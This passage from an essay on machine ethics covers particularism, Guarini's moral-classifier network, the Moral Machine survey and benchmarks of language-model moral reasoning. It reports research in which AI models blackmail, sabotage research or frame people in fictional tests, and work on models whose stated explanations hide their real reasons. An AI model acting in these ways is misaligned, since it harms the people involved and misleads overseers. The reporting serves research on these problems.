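Dancy answers that such additions would multiply until the full reason included nearly everything about the action, which would make it useless in deliberation. The seminar notes reply that it is hard to think of more than three or four additions for any of his examples. For a machine, the number of additions is the central issue, because designers can list four conditions on a promise but not thousands.

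Even if reasons change with context, they may change in regular ways. Critics of Dancy point out that principles could state when a feature counts and when it does not (*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). Kant arguably held that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action only when the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law. That principle is general even though happiness does not always count. Dancy objects that if holism is true, such principles would be "cosmic accidents". Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people could not extend their moral knowledge to new cases unless a finite number of considerations worked in a regular way. In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) adds that some reasons seem never to vary, such as the fact that an action makes an animal suffer.

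As a compromise, Richard Holton proposes that "Lying is wrong" means that an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", so that no other principle supersedes this one given the facts. A programmer could write this clause in one line, much like a default rule. But to apply it, the robot has to establish that nothing else in the situation matters, which is the frame problem again.

### Can a machine exercise moral judgment?

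In "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turn these doubts into an argument against autonomous weapons. John Danaher sets out the argument in *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015): a machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can reduce moral judgment to an exhaustive list of principles, and nobody can do that, so no machine can exercise moral judgment.

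Purves and colleagues rely on Dancy and on John McDowell for the claim about codification. McDowell argued in 1979 that any set of moral rules, however subtle, would sometimes give answers that strike us as wrong. Purves and colleagues leave open what moral judgment needs instead. It might be consciousness or practical wisdom, but they think no programmed machine could have it. They also cite Hubert Dreyfus, who held that a list of instructions cannot capture the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions.

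Their other argument would apply even to a machine that always did the right thing. On some leading accounts, an agent acts for a reason only if it has something like a belief that a fact counts in favour of the action, or if the fact strikes it as salient. Purves and colleagues think machines can do neither. They compare such a machine with a sociopathic soldier who behaves correctly but is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about recruiting large numbers of such soldiers. Purves and colleagues do not propose an absolute ban, and they accept that their objection could be outweighed if machines had a large enough moral advantage over human soldiers.

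Danaher replies that programmers don't have to codify morality, because they can write rules for learning and let a machine infer its own principles from cases. He also doubts that acting for the right reasons matters as much as results. Suppose a human soldier with sound moral judgment selects a wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment does so 5 per cent of the time. Danaher finds it hard to see why anyone should prefer the soldier. Purves and colleagues answer that just war theory requires combatants to act for the right reasons.

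That requirement matters less in a hospital, where a patient who needs a nurse benefits when one comes, whatever the robot's reason for calling. The robot's reasons still matter in a more modest sense. If it called in case A because the bed was by a window, it would be right by luck and would probably make a mistake with the next patient.

### Guarini's moral classifier

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. Marcello Guarini, who had argued against deductive readings of analogy, built a network to explore the idea.

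The network receives a short description of a case one phrase at a time. It has 8 input units for the current phrase and 24 hidden units that build up a representation of the whole case. Another 24 units store the previous values of the hidden units and serve as working memory. One output unit gives the verdict, with a target of 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. The descriptions use six motives and eight consequences, including revenge, self-defence and saving many innocent people.

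Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. Training worked far better when he gave it a verdict on each part of a case as the description unfolded, not only at the end. He gave it no moral principle and no information about which cases were similar.

One group of cases resembled Thomson's violinist argument. Guarini trained the network to classify allowing someone to die as permissible, and killing someone as impermissible, when the purpose was to escape an imposed burden. The network classified all 33 test cases of each kind the same way. Guarini then examined how the hidden units represented one of the killings. This representation was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, on a distance measure that accounts for the spread of each group. The network had represented the similarity that Thomson's argument depends on, although it classified the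 killing as impermissible.

To explain this, Guarini tested the features separately. The network classified killing alone as impermissible. When he replaced the action with a meaningless phrase and kept the escape from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. He concluded that killing counts against an action and escaping a burden counts in its favour, with different strengths in different layers of the network.

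The network is therefore evidence against the claim that programmers must codify morality before a machine can classify moral cases. But Guarini also found something like contributory principles in the network, although nobody had put them there, so it does not support Dancy's rejection of principles. Guarini argues that if each combination of features counted only as an indivisible whole, no one could learn from old cases how to judge new ones.

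Guarini also uses an example about people in a cave to argue that a reason can still count for or against an action when other reasons outweigh it. A large man is stuck in the only exit, and the others can escape by killing him, by badly wounding him or, in another version, by asking him to push harder. Even someone who thinks all three are permissible will see that killing him is more like wounding him than like asking him to push. This makes sense if the man's death still counts against killing him, even when killing him is permissible.

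The network's design barely addresses the problem of relevance. Guarini chose every phrase the network could take as input, and nearly all described something of obvious moral importance. The main exception was whether Jack or Jill was acting. The test cases used the same vocabulary as the training cases, so the network never had to recognize a new kind of fact. Guarini (2013) acknowledges in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* that such a network also cannot represent or offer reasons, though a further process might use the similarities it finds to reason about cases.

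Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that larger networks would close the gap, because learning properly from moral examples requires sharing a human form of life. Graff thinks machines are unlikely to achieve full moral competence but might manage in restricted areas of public morality that need less sensitivity. A hospital ward is only partly such an area. A robot can easily check whether a patient has taken a dose, but it may not recognise that a refusal comes from fear of a particular nurse.

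### Larson's claim about abduction

If a machine cannot be given a complete list of relevant facts, it might work out for itself what could matter. That would be abduction in Peirce's sense, the generation of hypotheses. The computer scientist Erik Larson considers abduction beyond existing methods. According to the publisher's summary of his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, reproduced by LibraryAware, engineers "have no idea how to program human reasoning".

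Larson argues that abduction "for now" has no adequate computational account, as William Dembski summarises him in Mind Matters' *No AI Overlords?* (2021). This is weaker than the claim people sometimes attribute to him, that nobody could ever program abduction. A review in The Wire Science notes that Larson wants to debunk the idea that true AI is inevitable, not that it is possible. Abductive logic programs do not refute him, because their designers list the hypotheses in advance. The hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis when it could come from anything one knows.

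Recent AI systems have become much better at something close to this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem was the standard for comparison.

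The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A score of 2 means reaching the same result with half the computing time. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' on average. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores had not accelerated in the same way.

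To choose a good next experiment, a researcher usually has to guess why the last one turned out as it did. The result is therefore strong evidence that AI systems can come up with useful hypotheses. It is less direct evidence about explanation, because Jaffe and Sherburn scored the finished solutions and not the explanations behind them. They also supplied the problems, so the models did not have to decide what was worth investigating.

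Models have done worse when asked to judge which ideas deserve pursuit. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 per cent of the time. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at sorting management research pitches into four levels of quality. Training language models on journals' past decisions improved their judgment.

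All three studies concern scientific hypotheses, not moral ones. TasteVal scored every solution a model submitted, so the model could abandon a bad idea and try again. If the care robot calls a nurse in case B, it can find out whether the patient recovered, but no measurement can show whether breaking the promise was right.

The training on journal decisions is the closest parallel to learning from moral precedents. It suggests that a machine can learn a kind of judgment from past verdicts that nobody has managed to write down. But success was measured against what journals had published. A hospital could train a robot in the same way to predict its nurses' verdicts, but it would still need a reason to think the robot should act on them.

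### From what people judge to what a machine ought to do

*The moral psychology of artificial intelligence* (Bonnefon, 2024) discusses, among other questions, how driverless cars should distribute risk. The Moral Machine, an online survey about such cars, collected far more verdicts than any hospital could. Visitors saw a car in an unavoidable accident and chose who should die. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people of high social status, such as executives, over homeless people.

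Suppose a designer concludes from the survey that a car ought to spare the executive. The survey supports only the premise that most respondents would spare the executive. In 1740 David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Here the missing premise is that a car ought to do what most respondents would choose. Another survey might find that most people accept this premise, but that wouldn't show that the premise is true.

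The designer could answer that the inference does not have to be deductive, because widespread agreement is evidence that people are right. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliable they are. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority has about an 84 per cent chance of being right. If each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority's chance is about 16 per cent. With millions of such people, the majority is almost certain to be right at 55 per cent and almost certain to be wrong at 45 per cent. Collecting more answers does not help anyone find out whether each person is more likely to be right than wrong.

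There are good reasons to doubt the judgments of the Moral Machine's respondents about social status. They were volunteers, many of them young men, who made quick choices about strangers and bore no responsibility for the results. In 2017 the German transport ministry's ethics commission had already rejected distinguishing between people by personal features, such as age or sex, in unavoidable accidents.

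Prejudice can be harder to see in a hospital's records. Suppose nurses call a colleague more readily for patients who speak their own language. They cite the missed dose when they call and the patient's refusal when they don't, and either reason is respectable. The case base would then contain precedents with identical factors but conflicting decisions, and the robot could not identify the cause because nobody had recorded the patients' languages.

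### Where a verdict's authority could come from

The is-ought objection is weaker against verdicts that the designers themselves accept. "The nurses judged that the robot should call" is a fact about the nurses. If the designers agree with the nurses and therefore store the moral claim "the robot should call", they have supplied a moral premise. The robot then does not have to derive an "ought" from facts alone, although the designers need grounds for agreeing with the claim.

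John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is a way to find such grounds. People start with judgments made calmly and with no stake in the outcome. They look for principles that account for these judgments, then revise the judgments or the principles until they agree. Someone who preferred to save the executive may also believe that all lives have equal worth. That person has to give up one of these views or explain how they are compatible, and most people would probably drop the preference.

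The robot's designers might begin with the verdict in case 1 and the principle that health matters more than a patient's wishes. They then imagine a patient who refuses a vitamin tablet. Calling a nurse seems wrong, so they limit the principle to serious harm. If they discover that the missed dose in case 1 was also only a vitamin, they have to give up their original verdict. Reflective equilibrium therefore allows for mistakes in the record, which the reason model on its own does not.

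Critics object that prejudices can fit together too. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that making beliefs coherent adds little support if people had no reason to trust them in the first place. Defenders reply that every inquiry has to start from something that seems credible. They also favour a wider version of the method, in which judgments and principles must fit with scientific findings and survive comparison with rival moral theories.

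A machine would have trouble doing all this by itself. Guarini thinks comparing cases can help with consistency in a limited area, but that keeping a whole set of beliefs coherent takes too much computation.

Expert consensus would reduce the number of doubtful starting points, and the Andersons train their programs on cases about which ethicists agree. But it is unclear who counts as a moral expert, and David McNaughton, who defends particularism, has argued that we might reasonably distrust the idea of moral expertise. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's.

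Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only the labels they felt strongly confident about. A hospital could take the same precaution with its panel. This should make the panel's verdicts more trustworthy, but it would also tend to remove cases like B, since few people would feel strongly confident about them.

Other answers rest on procedure. A court's decision binds people who think it mistaken, because the court had the right to decide. Townsend and colleagues argue that consultation gives rules legitimacy, which suggests that a hospital committee that included patients and published its reasons might have similar authority over a robot. The Moral Machine's respondents had no such authority, since nobody had asked them to make policy and they did not have to answer to anyone affected. A fair procedure can still produce a cruel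 rule, so defenders of these answers usually add rights that no vote may override. They also assume that people ought to respect the results of fair procedures, which is itself a moral premise.

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, wants a machine to have moral principles that do not depend on its training data. His example of what can go wrong is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was soon posting abuse. Microsoft took it down the same day. Olson argues that a machine that learns good norms from good data is merely lucky, since it would have learned the opposite from bad data.

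To depend less on this luck, the machine should try to justify each norm it learns by tracing it to a first principle, such as the worth of a human being. If someone tells it to hate a group of people, it can record that some people hold this view without adopting it. Olson does not expect the machine to justify mere conventions this way, such as wearing a business suit to a meeting. It has to learn those from other people.

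Olson proposes a test based on questions that psychologists put to children. Researchers would train a machine on correct norms, then on a second set that reverses them. The machine's beliefs about clothing should change, but it should still believe that hitting people with a bat is wrong. He did not run the test in the paper.

Olson also raises an objection to his own proposal. The machine accepts its first principles because its designers entered them, and "because the designers say so" is as much a fact about people as "because Twitter users say so". He replies that very abstract principles depend less on one society's outlook, but he does not claim to have answered the objection. Abstract principles also give little help with case B. The robot can trace the missed dose to a principle against harm and the promise to a principle of respect, but it still needs a way to rank the two principles.

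### What would count as progress

To make progress on relevance, researchers would need tests in which nobody selects the facts in advance. They could give a robot complete ward notes, in pairs that differ in one detail, such as whether a doctor cancelled the dose, and measure whether it notices the details that matter to experienced nurses and ignores the rest. Some notes should omit an important fact, to see whether the robot asks for it. To test moral abduction, researchers could check whether the robot suggests a value that no designer had listed, that the nurses recognise as their own, and that predicts their verdicts on new cases.

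Such records could also provide evidence on the dispute with Dancy if designers counted how many new exceptions they need for each further hundred cases. If the number fell towards zero, a usable code for that ward would look achievable. If it stayed level after thousands of cases, particularists would have much better evidence than a few examples about books and worms.

Researchers cannot measure progress on authority by agreement with the existing verdicts. They could instead plant biased verdicts in a case base, for example by reversing some decisions about patients who speak another language, and check whether the robot detects them. They could also compare panels of nurses, patients and ethicists who had not discussed the cases with one another, and run Olson's test on the norms the robot learned. To score the planted verdicts as errors, though, the researchers must already have decided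 that a patient's language should make no difference.

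## How language models handle moral analogy, induction and abduction

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can read ward notes as they stand, so the designers of a care robot would not have to reduce a patient to *h*, *c*, *r* and *p*. Given case B, the model will immediately recommend something and offer reasons. It may cite a precedent, a general rule or an underlying value, but it can cite a precedent without having compared case B with it. Researchers have therefore begun to test models' moral reasoning as well as their verdicts, though they have tested some kinds of inference much more than others.

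### From a value to a precept to a verdict

In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Alessio Galatolo and colleagues present AMAeval, a test of whether language models could serve as artificial moral assistants. Such an assistant would help people think through a moral problem instead of deciding it for them, so its reasoning matters more than its verdict.

AMAeval divides moral reasoning into two steps. The model first derives a precept, a rule of conduct for the situation, from an abstract value. It then checks whether an action and its consequences satisfy the precept. Galatolo and colleagues call the first step abductive and the second deductive. In one scenario, a doctor learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. The value of sanctity yields the precept that one should uphold the sanctity of life, and helping the patient die violates that precept.

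They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to write 40 scenarios and to derive precepts from five values: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For half the scenarios, they also generated arguments for and against an action satisfying a precept. Human judges from a pool of eight, all graduate students or above, scored each derivation from 1 (unconvincing) to 4 (convincing) or marked the value as irrelevant. The judges also marked each check of whether an action satisfied a precept as correct or incorrect. Their agreement was fairly good, at about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

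One derivation with the lowest score was about Clara, who discovers that her father is defrauding elderly people. It started from loyalty and ended with the precept that loyalty should not come at the expense of justice, which may be good advice but hardly follows from loyalty.

The researchers tested 18 models that anyone can download. Each model judged the stored reasoning and also wrote its own. The researchers trained an automatic grader on the human ratings and used it to assess whether the new reasoning was good. The table shows the percentages of correct judgments and of written reasoning that passed the grader.

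| Model | Judging derivations | Judging checks | Writing derivations | Writing checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 39 | 71 | 70 | 97 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 38 | 67 | 80 | 98 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28 | 69 | 47 | 90 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 27 | 49 | 40 | 25 |

Qwen 2.5-32B had the best overall score, just ahead of Gemma 3-12B. Every model did worse on derivations than on checks, except Llama 3.2-1B when it wrote its own reasoning.

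The judging scores exaggerate this difference, because a derivation had five possible labels and a check had only two. A fairer comparison is with a program that always gives the most common label. It would be right about 36 per cent of the time on derivations, since the judges gave 71 of the 200 the top score, and about 56 per cent of the time on checks. Qwen 2.5-32B beat this program by 4 percentage points on derivations and 14 on checks, so some difference remains. Thirteen of the 18 models judged derivations less accurately than the program would have, although this measure counts a score of 3 instead of 4 as completely wrong.

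When the models wrote their own reasoning, the grader gave a simple pass or fail on both tasks, so the number of labels no longer matters. But the grader agreed with the human ratings only about 75 per cent of the time. If half of the items in the grader's own trial were good, and it made the same kinds of mistakes on new text, then Qwen's pass rate of 97 per cent for checks implies that at least 93 per cent of them were good. On the same assumptions, its pass rate for derivations was 70 per cent, but the true share of good ones could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent, depending on whether the grader mostly accepted bad derivations or rejected good ones. The evidence that models can check an action against a precept is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are poor at deriving one.

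Galatolo and colleagues also left out closed models, to promote open research. They left out reasoning models, which write long workings before they answer, because they thought these workings often resembled a stream of consciousness more than proper reasoning. Their results therefore don't show how well the strongest current systems would do.

### Is deriving a precept abduction?

AMAeval treats abduction as inferring, from a given or assumed fact, a second fact that would imply it. The assumed fact is that someone is loyal in the situation. The model looks for a precept such that following it there implies being loyal, much as a hypothesis implies the observation it explains.

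The logical form is similar, but in AMAeval there is nothing to explain. When Ben's friends condemn opening letters and listening at doors, a hypothesis about what they value has to explain those verdicts. In AMAeval the value is given, and the precept describes how to live up to it. People who write abductive logic programs might still call this abduction, because their programs also abduce actions that would achieve a goal. Moral philosophers would more likely call it specification, Henry Richardson's term for making a general norm more definite in particular circumstances. The instructions for GPT-4o also call for step-by-step reasoning from the value to the precept, with each sentence following logically from the previous one, rather than a search for hypotheses.

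The choice of word matters because the two directions require different abilities. A robot that did well on AMAeval could turn "care" into "call a nurse when a missed dose may cause harm". To learn from cases 1 and 2, it would have to work back from the verdicts to the values, which AMAeval does not test. AMAeval scores, whether high or low, are therefore weak evidence about abduction to values.

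### Noticing what matters

*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice the considerations that a good analysis of a moral dilemma should mention. Philosophers wrote a list of criteria for each dilemma, and the leading models' free-form answers met only about 60 to 75 per cent of them. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) suspected that the task lowered the scores, because a good essay on a dilemma doesn't have to mention everything its author has noticed.

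They asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84–89 per cent of the philosophers' points, compared with 68–72 per cent for the same models' free-form answers. Four small models improved more, from 53–58 per cent to 81–86 per cent.

On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that eleven models made and the philosophers did not, and 2,542 that only the philosophers made. But about four-fifths of the models' surplus came from two categories: practical wisdom, which included advice such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and humility about the limits of one's knowledge. The philosophers had slightly more unmatched points about consequences, 917 to 878.

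Finally, they argued that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. GPT-5.4 proposed more general wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it, and together they changed 44 per cent of the criteria. The average score of 13 models rose from 71 to 89 per cent. But more general criteria usually raise scores, and both models were among those tested. The new criteria also hardly distinguish strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90. Perhaps small models are almost as good at this task, or perhaps any sensible answer now meets most of the criteria. Scoring each model's list against the philosophers' criteria for a different dilemma could help settle this. If the list still met most of them, a high score would be little evidence that a model is good at the task.

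Despite these doubts, the results suggest that a language model could help designers choose the factors for a robot's case base, including some they had overlooked. The model would still have to rank the factors, because listing both the missed dose and the promise does not settle case B. The dilemmas were also tidy descriptions, written to include the relevant facts. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could write good criteria and still fail in a messier setting, where it has to find those facts itself.

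### Learning a moral theory from examples

An and Du (2026) tested a form of induction in *MoralReason*. They asked whether a model that learns what a utilitarian would do in some dilemmas will also make utilitarian choices in new ones.

They began with 680 dilemmas on which people had disagreed, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the action that utilitarianism, deontology (which judges actions by duties and prohibitions) and virtue ethics would each favour. The labels differed between theories in 171 dilemmas. One of these concerned a wounded enemy soldier who would soon be able to fight again. Claude labelled killing him as the utilitarian choice and sparing him as the choice under the other two theories.

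An and Du used 119 of these dilemmas for training and another 50 for testing. They trained three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, one for each theory. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's better attempts. An attempt earned 3 points for choosing the theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other action, and lost 3 for an unclear choice. It also gained 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to a maximum of 2. An attempt that chose the wrong action could therefore still score 1 point if it used enough of the listed words.

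The three test scores measure how closely the model's choices match each theory and are scaled to add up to 1. Training on utilitarian choices raised the utilitarian score from 0.21 to 0.96, and training on deontological choices raised the deontological score from 0.21 to 0.66. The score for virtue ethics started at 0.59 and did not improve. Because the scaling widens the differences between theories, a score of 0.96 does not mean the model chose the utilitarian action in 96 per cent of the dilemmas.

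The model learned something that carried over to new dilemmas, but it may not have been utilitarianism. An and Du report that the first of the two actions was the deontological choice in about 75 per cent of dilemmas and the utilitarian choice in about 59 per cent. The theories disagree in only a quarter of the 680 dilemmas, so if these rates hold for the full set, the second action must be the utilitarian choice in more than 60 per cent of the disagreements. A model could therefore have improved a lot just by learning to prefer the second action. Swapping the order of the actions in the test would show whether it had learned this preference.

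The scores are also somewhat inflated, because An and Du reported each model at the point in training where it did best on the test dilemmas. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse. Because the labels came from Claude, the models could learn at most Claude's understanding of each theory. A hospital's records would be harder to learn from, because nurses follow no single theory and don't always agree.

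### Case repositories

Direct tests of moral analogy seem rare. None of these studies tests whether a model given a decided case applies the same verdict to a new case with the same structure. The nearest example may be a 2025 benchmark by Marcuzzo and colleagues, which Zhu and Lazar cite. It uses fables to assess abstract moral reasoning, and understanding a fable requires looking past the particular animals to the relations between them.

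In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo discusses a proposal by a team at the University of Washington to guide language models with a repository of cases to reason from. The main alternative he considers is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a list of written principles. A principle such as "do what is good for humanity" leaves the model to interpret "good" from its training data, and its interpretation in a new situation is hard to predict. Cases would make the meaning more definite. They also let people agree on what to do in a particular situation without agreeing on why, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement.

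To build its repository, the Washington team first collected seed cases, mainly legal questions from Reddit. In one, someone wanted a legal strategy for a mobile game company. The team wrote five possible responses, ranging from a warning that the question broke the content policy to a specific answer, and asked legal experts which they preferred and what would change their minds. The experts might say, for example, that it matters whether many of the players are children. A language model then generated versions of the case that varied the players' ages, and members of the public judged how good an AI's responses to them were. A model trained on the repository would eventually extrapolate from these judgments to new questions, but nobody had yet trained one when Caputo wrote.

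The same procedure would work for the care robot's record. If nurses said that case 1 depended on how dangerous it was to miss the dose, a language model could write versions in which the dose is a vitamin, an antibiotic or insulin, each with a delay of an hour and of a day. A panel could then say at which versions it would stop overriding the patient's refusal.

Caputo objects that the experts decide which differences the repository explores. As Sunstein points out, any two cases are alike and unlike in countless ways. The repository's cases will not vary in ways that no expert mentions, and showing every important difference would require cases for almost every possible situation. Caputo would let members of the public choose the principles, have a language model generate cases that test their meaning, and ask the same people to judge the cases. This would make the choice more democratic,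 but non-experts can overlook things too.

Varying one feature at a time can also miss how features combine. In case 2, the refusal and the promise together outweighed the patient's confusion. If neither would have done so alone, a series of cases that changed only one of them would not reveal how the two combine with other facts.

### Cases with and without explanations

Anthropic's experiments with its own models suggest that what a model learns from a case depends on whether the case comes with an explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

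They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses under instructions that encouraged the AI to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. With the best instructions, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, but it explained why more often in the more effective set.

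The contrast resembles the one between the result and reason models of precedent. In both settings, each case provides more information when its reasons are stated.

Training a model on near-copies of a test may fix only the behaviour that the test measures. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such examples, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

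Examples less similar to the test worked better. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The AI faced no temptation and took no action itself. Yet training on these examples improved the test score as much as the best near-copies did, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in an older version of the audits. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers skipped the last preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

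These results suggest that a repository should cover varied situations and store the panel's reasons along with its preferred responses. They don't count against learning from cases, because the advice examples were cases too. They don't establish that the reasons alone made the difference, since the advice examples also had different subjects and drew directly on the constitution. The comparison among near-copies isolates the effect of the reasons better, because the situations were of the same kind. But the right answer in those situations was clear, since an AI should not blackmail an engineer. Learning to explain that answer may not help it with harder decisions, such as weighing a promise against a missed dose.

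### Stated reasons and operative reasons

Suppose the robot calls a nurse in case 1 and explains that the patient has missed a dose. The call is right, and the missed dose is a good reason for it. But the model may have called because the notes were long, or because most of its training examples ended with a call. The missed dose would then be its stated reason but not its operative reason, the one that produced the answer. It would be right only by luck, like the robot that called because the bed was by a window.

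A language model's explanation of its answer can be misleading. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and their step-by-step explanations supported the choice without mentioning the pattern.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for a similar gap in moral reasoning. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including that of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug that he cannot afford for his dying wife. Other AI models sorted more than 600 answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the models' answers, compared with about a fifth of human answers. About half of human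 answers belong to stage 4, which appeals to law and social order.

The average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across dilemmas, and asking a model to reason step by step or to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that training models to please human raters has taught them to use the language of mature moral reasoning without doing the reasoning. For most models, the stated reasons and the chosen action were broadly consistent. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest gaps, giving justifications from the top stages for choices that the researchers considered typical of stages 3 and 4.

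I think this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Kohlberg assigned stages to justifications, not to choices, and held that people at the same stage could disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug. So a choice that people at a lower stage often make doesn't necessarily contradict a higher-stage justification. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the top stages resemble what training rewards, and that the AI judges may respond to the same language. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models have no childhood and do not develop through stages, so a high stage may show only that they can talk fluently about rights and principles.

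A model can also stay at one stage and still respond to the details of a dilemma. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that, in reasoning about trolley problems, more capable models appealed more to duties when the two groups at risk were the same size, and more to consequences when one group was larger. An argument from universal rights and one from everyone's welfare could both count as high-stage, so this shift wouldn't necessarily change a model's stage.

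In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models, using the same five values as AMAeval. For each value, they averaged a model's activity over scenarios that involve it and subtracted the average over other scenarios, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. For example, when they pushed the activity along the direction for loyalty, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire moved towards loyalty. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and value, the answers changed roughly in proportion to the push.

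A model's moral vocabulary is therefore connected to internal states that can change its answers. But artificially altering a state can change an answer even if that state has little effect in normal use. Yu and colleagues show that something like a concept of care can influence a model, but not that it determines what the model recommends for a particular patient.

A simpler experiment would test analogy and operative reasons together. Researchers could give a model cases 1 and 2 with their stated reasons, tell it to respect these precedents, and ask for verdicts in A and B. Under the reason model, it must recommend calling in A and may recommend either option in B. They would then reverse case 1, so that the patient's refusal was the nurses' reason for not calling, and ask again. The model may now recommend either option in A but must recommend not calling in B, because a refusal that outweighs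 a missed dose still outweighs it when a promise supports the refusal. If the model still recommends calling in B and cites case 1 in support, it has mentioned the precedent without following it.

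## Whether revisable conclusions are safe to act on

Precedent requires the care robot to call the nurse in case 1. If the robot has also promised the patient privacy, the facts match case B, and the robot may choose whether to call. A hospital might hesitate to let a machine act on conclusions that a single extra fact can remove. Some objections to letting it do so are stronger than others, and some replies to one objection strengthen another.

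### What a test can establish

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot therapist that reasons with ranked default rules. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. One rule protects private information, such as the patient's location, but a higher-ranked rule requires the chatbot to report a foreseeable risk of harm, so it must report. If the patient also asks it not to intervene, a rule about following patients' wishes applies too. Nobody has ranked that rule against the duty to report, so the chatbot may either report or follow the patient's wishes. A tester who tried only the first message would see the right answer but would not learn that the added request can change it.

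Random testing would often miss such cases. If the robot makes no mistakes with 300 patients drawn at random from a ward, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that it errs with fewer than 1 per cent of such patients. But if one patient in 10,000 has an unusual feature that reverses the right verdict, the chance that the test included any of them is only about 3 per cent. Jakob Stenseke (2025) points out in *How to build nice robots* that most advanced AI models have benchmark results but no mathematical guarantee of performance.

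Any program whose answers depend on many facts is difficult to test. A strict rule to call whenever a patient misses a dose is easier to test, but only because it leaves out every other fact, including whether a doctor has cancelled the dose.

Explicit reasons make part of the testing easier. The care robot's four considerations can combine in 16 ways, and twenty considerations can combine in about a million, so a computer can check the verdict for every combination. Under the reason model, engineers also know that once precedent requires the robot to call, further reasons for calling cannot reverse that verdict.

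Jahn and colleagues divide their agent into three parts, partly so that engineers can verify them separately. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible, a decision-making module picks a specific action, and a guard blocks any action that isn't of a permissible type. However, checking the moral module does not show whether the robot will recognise a patient's mumbled refusal or notice an important fact that nobody listed in advance.

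### Misleading facts and false teaching

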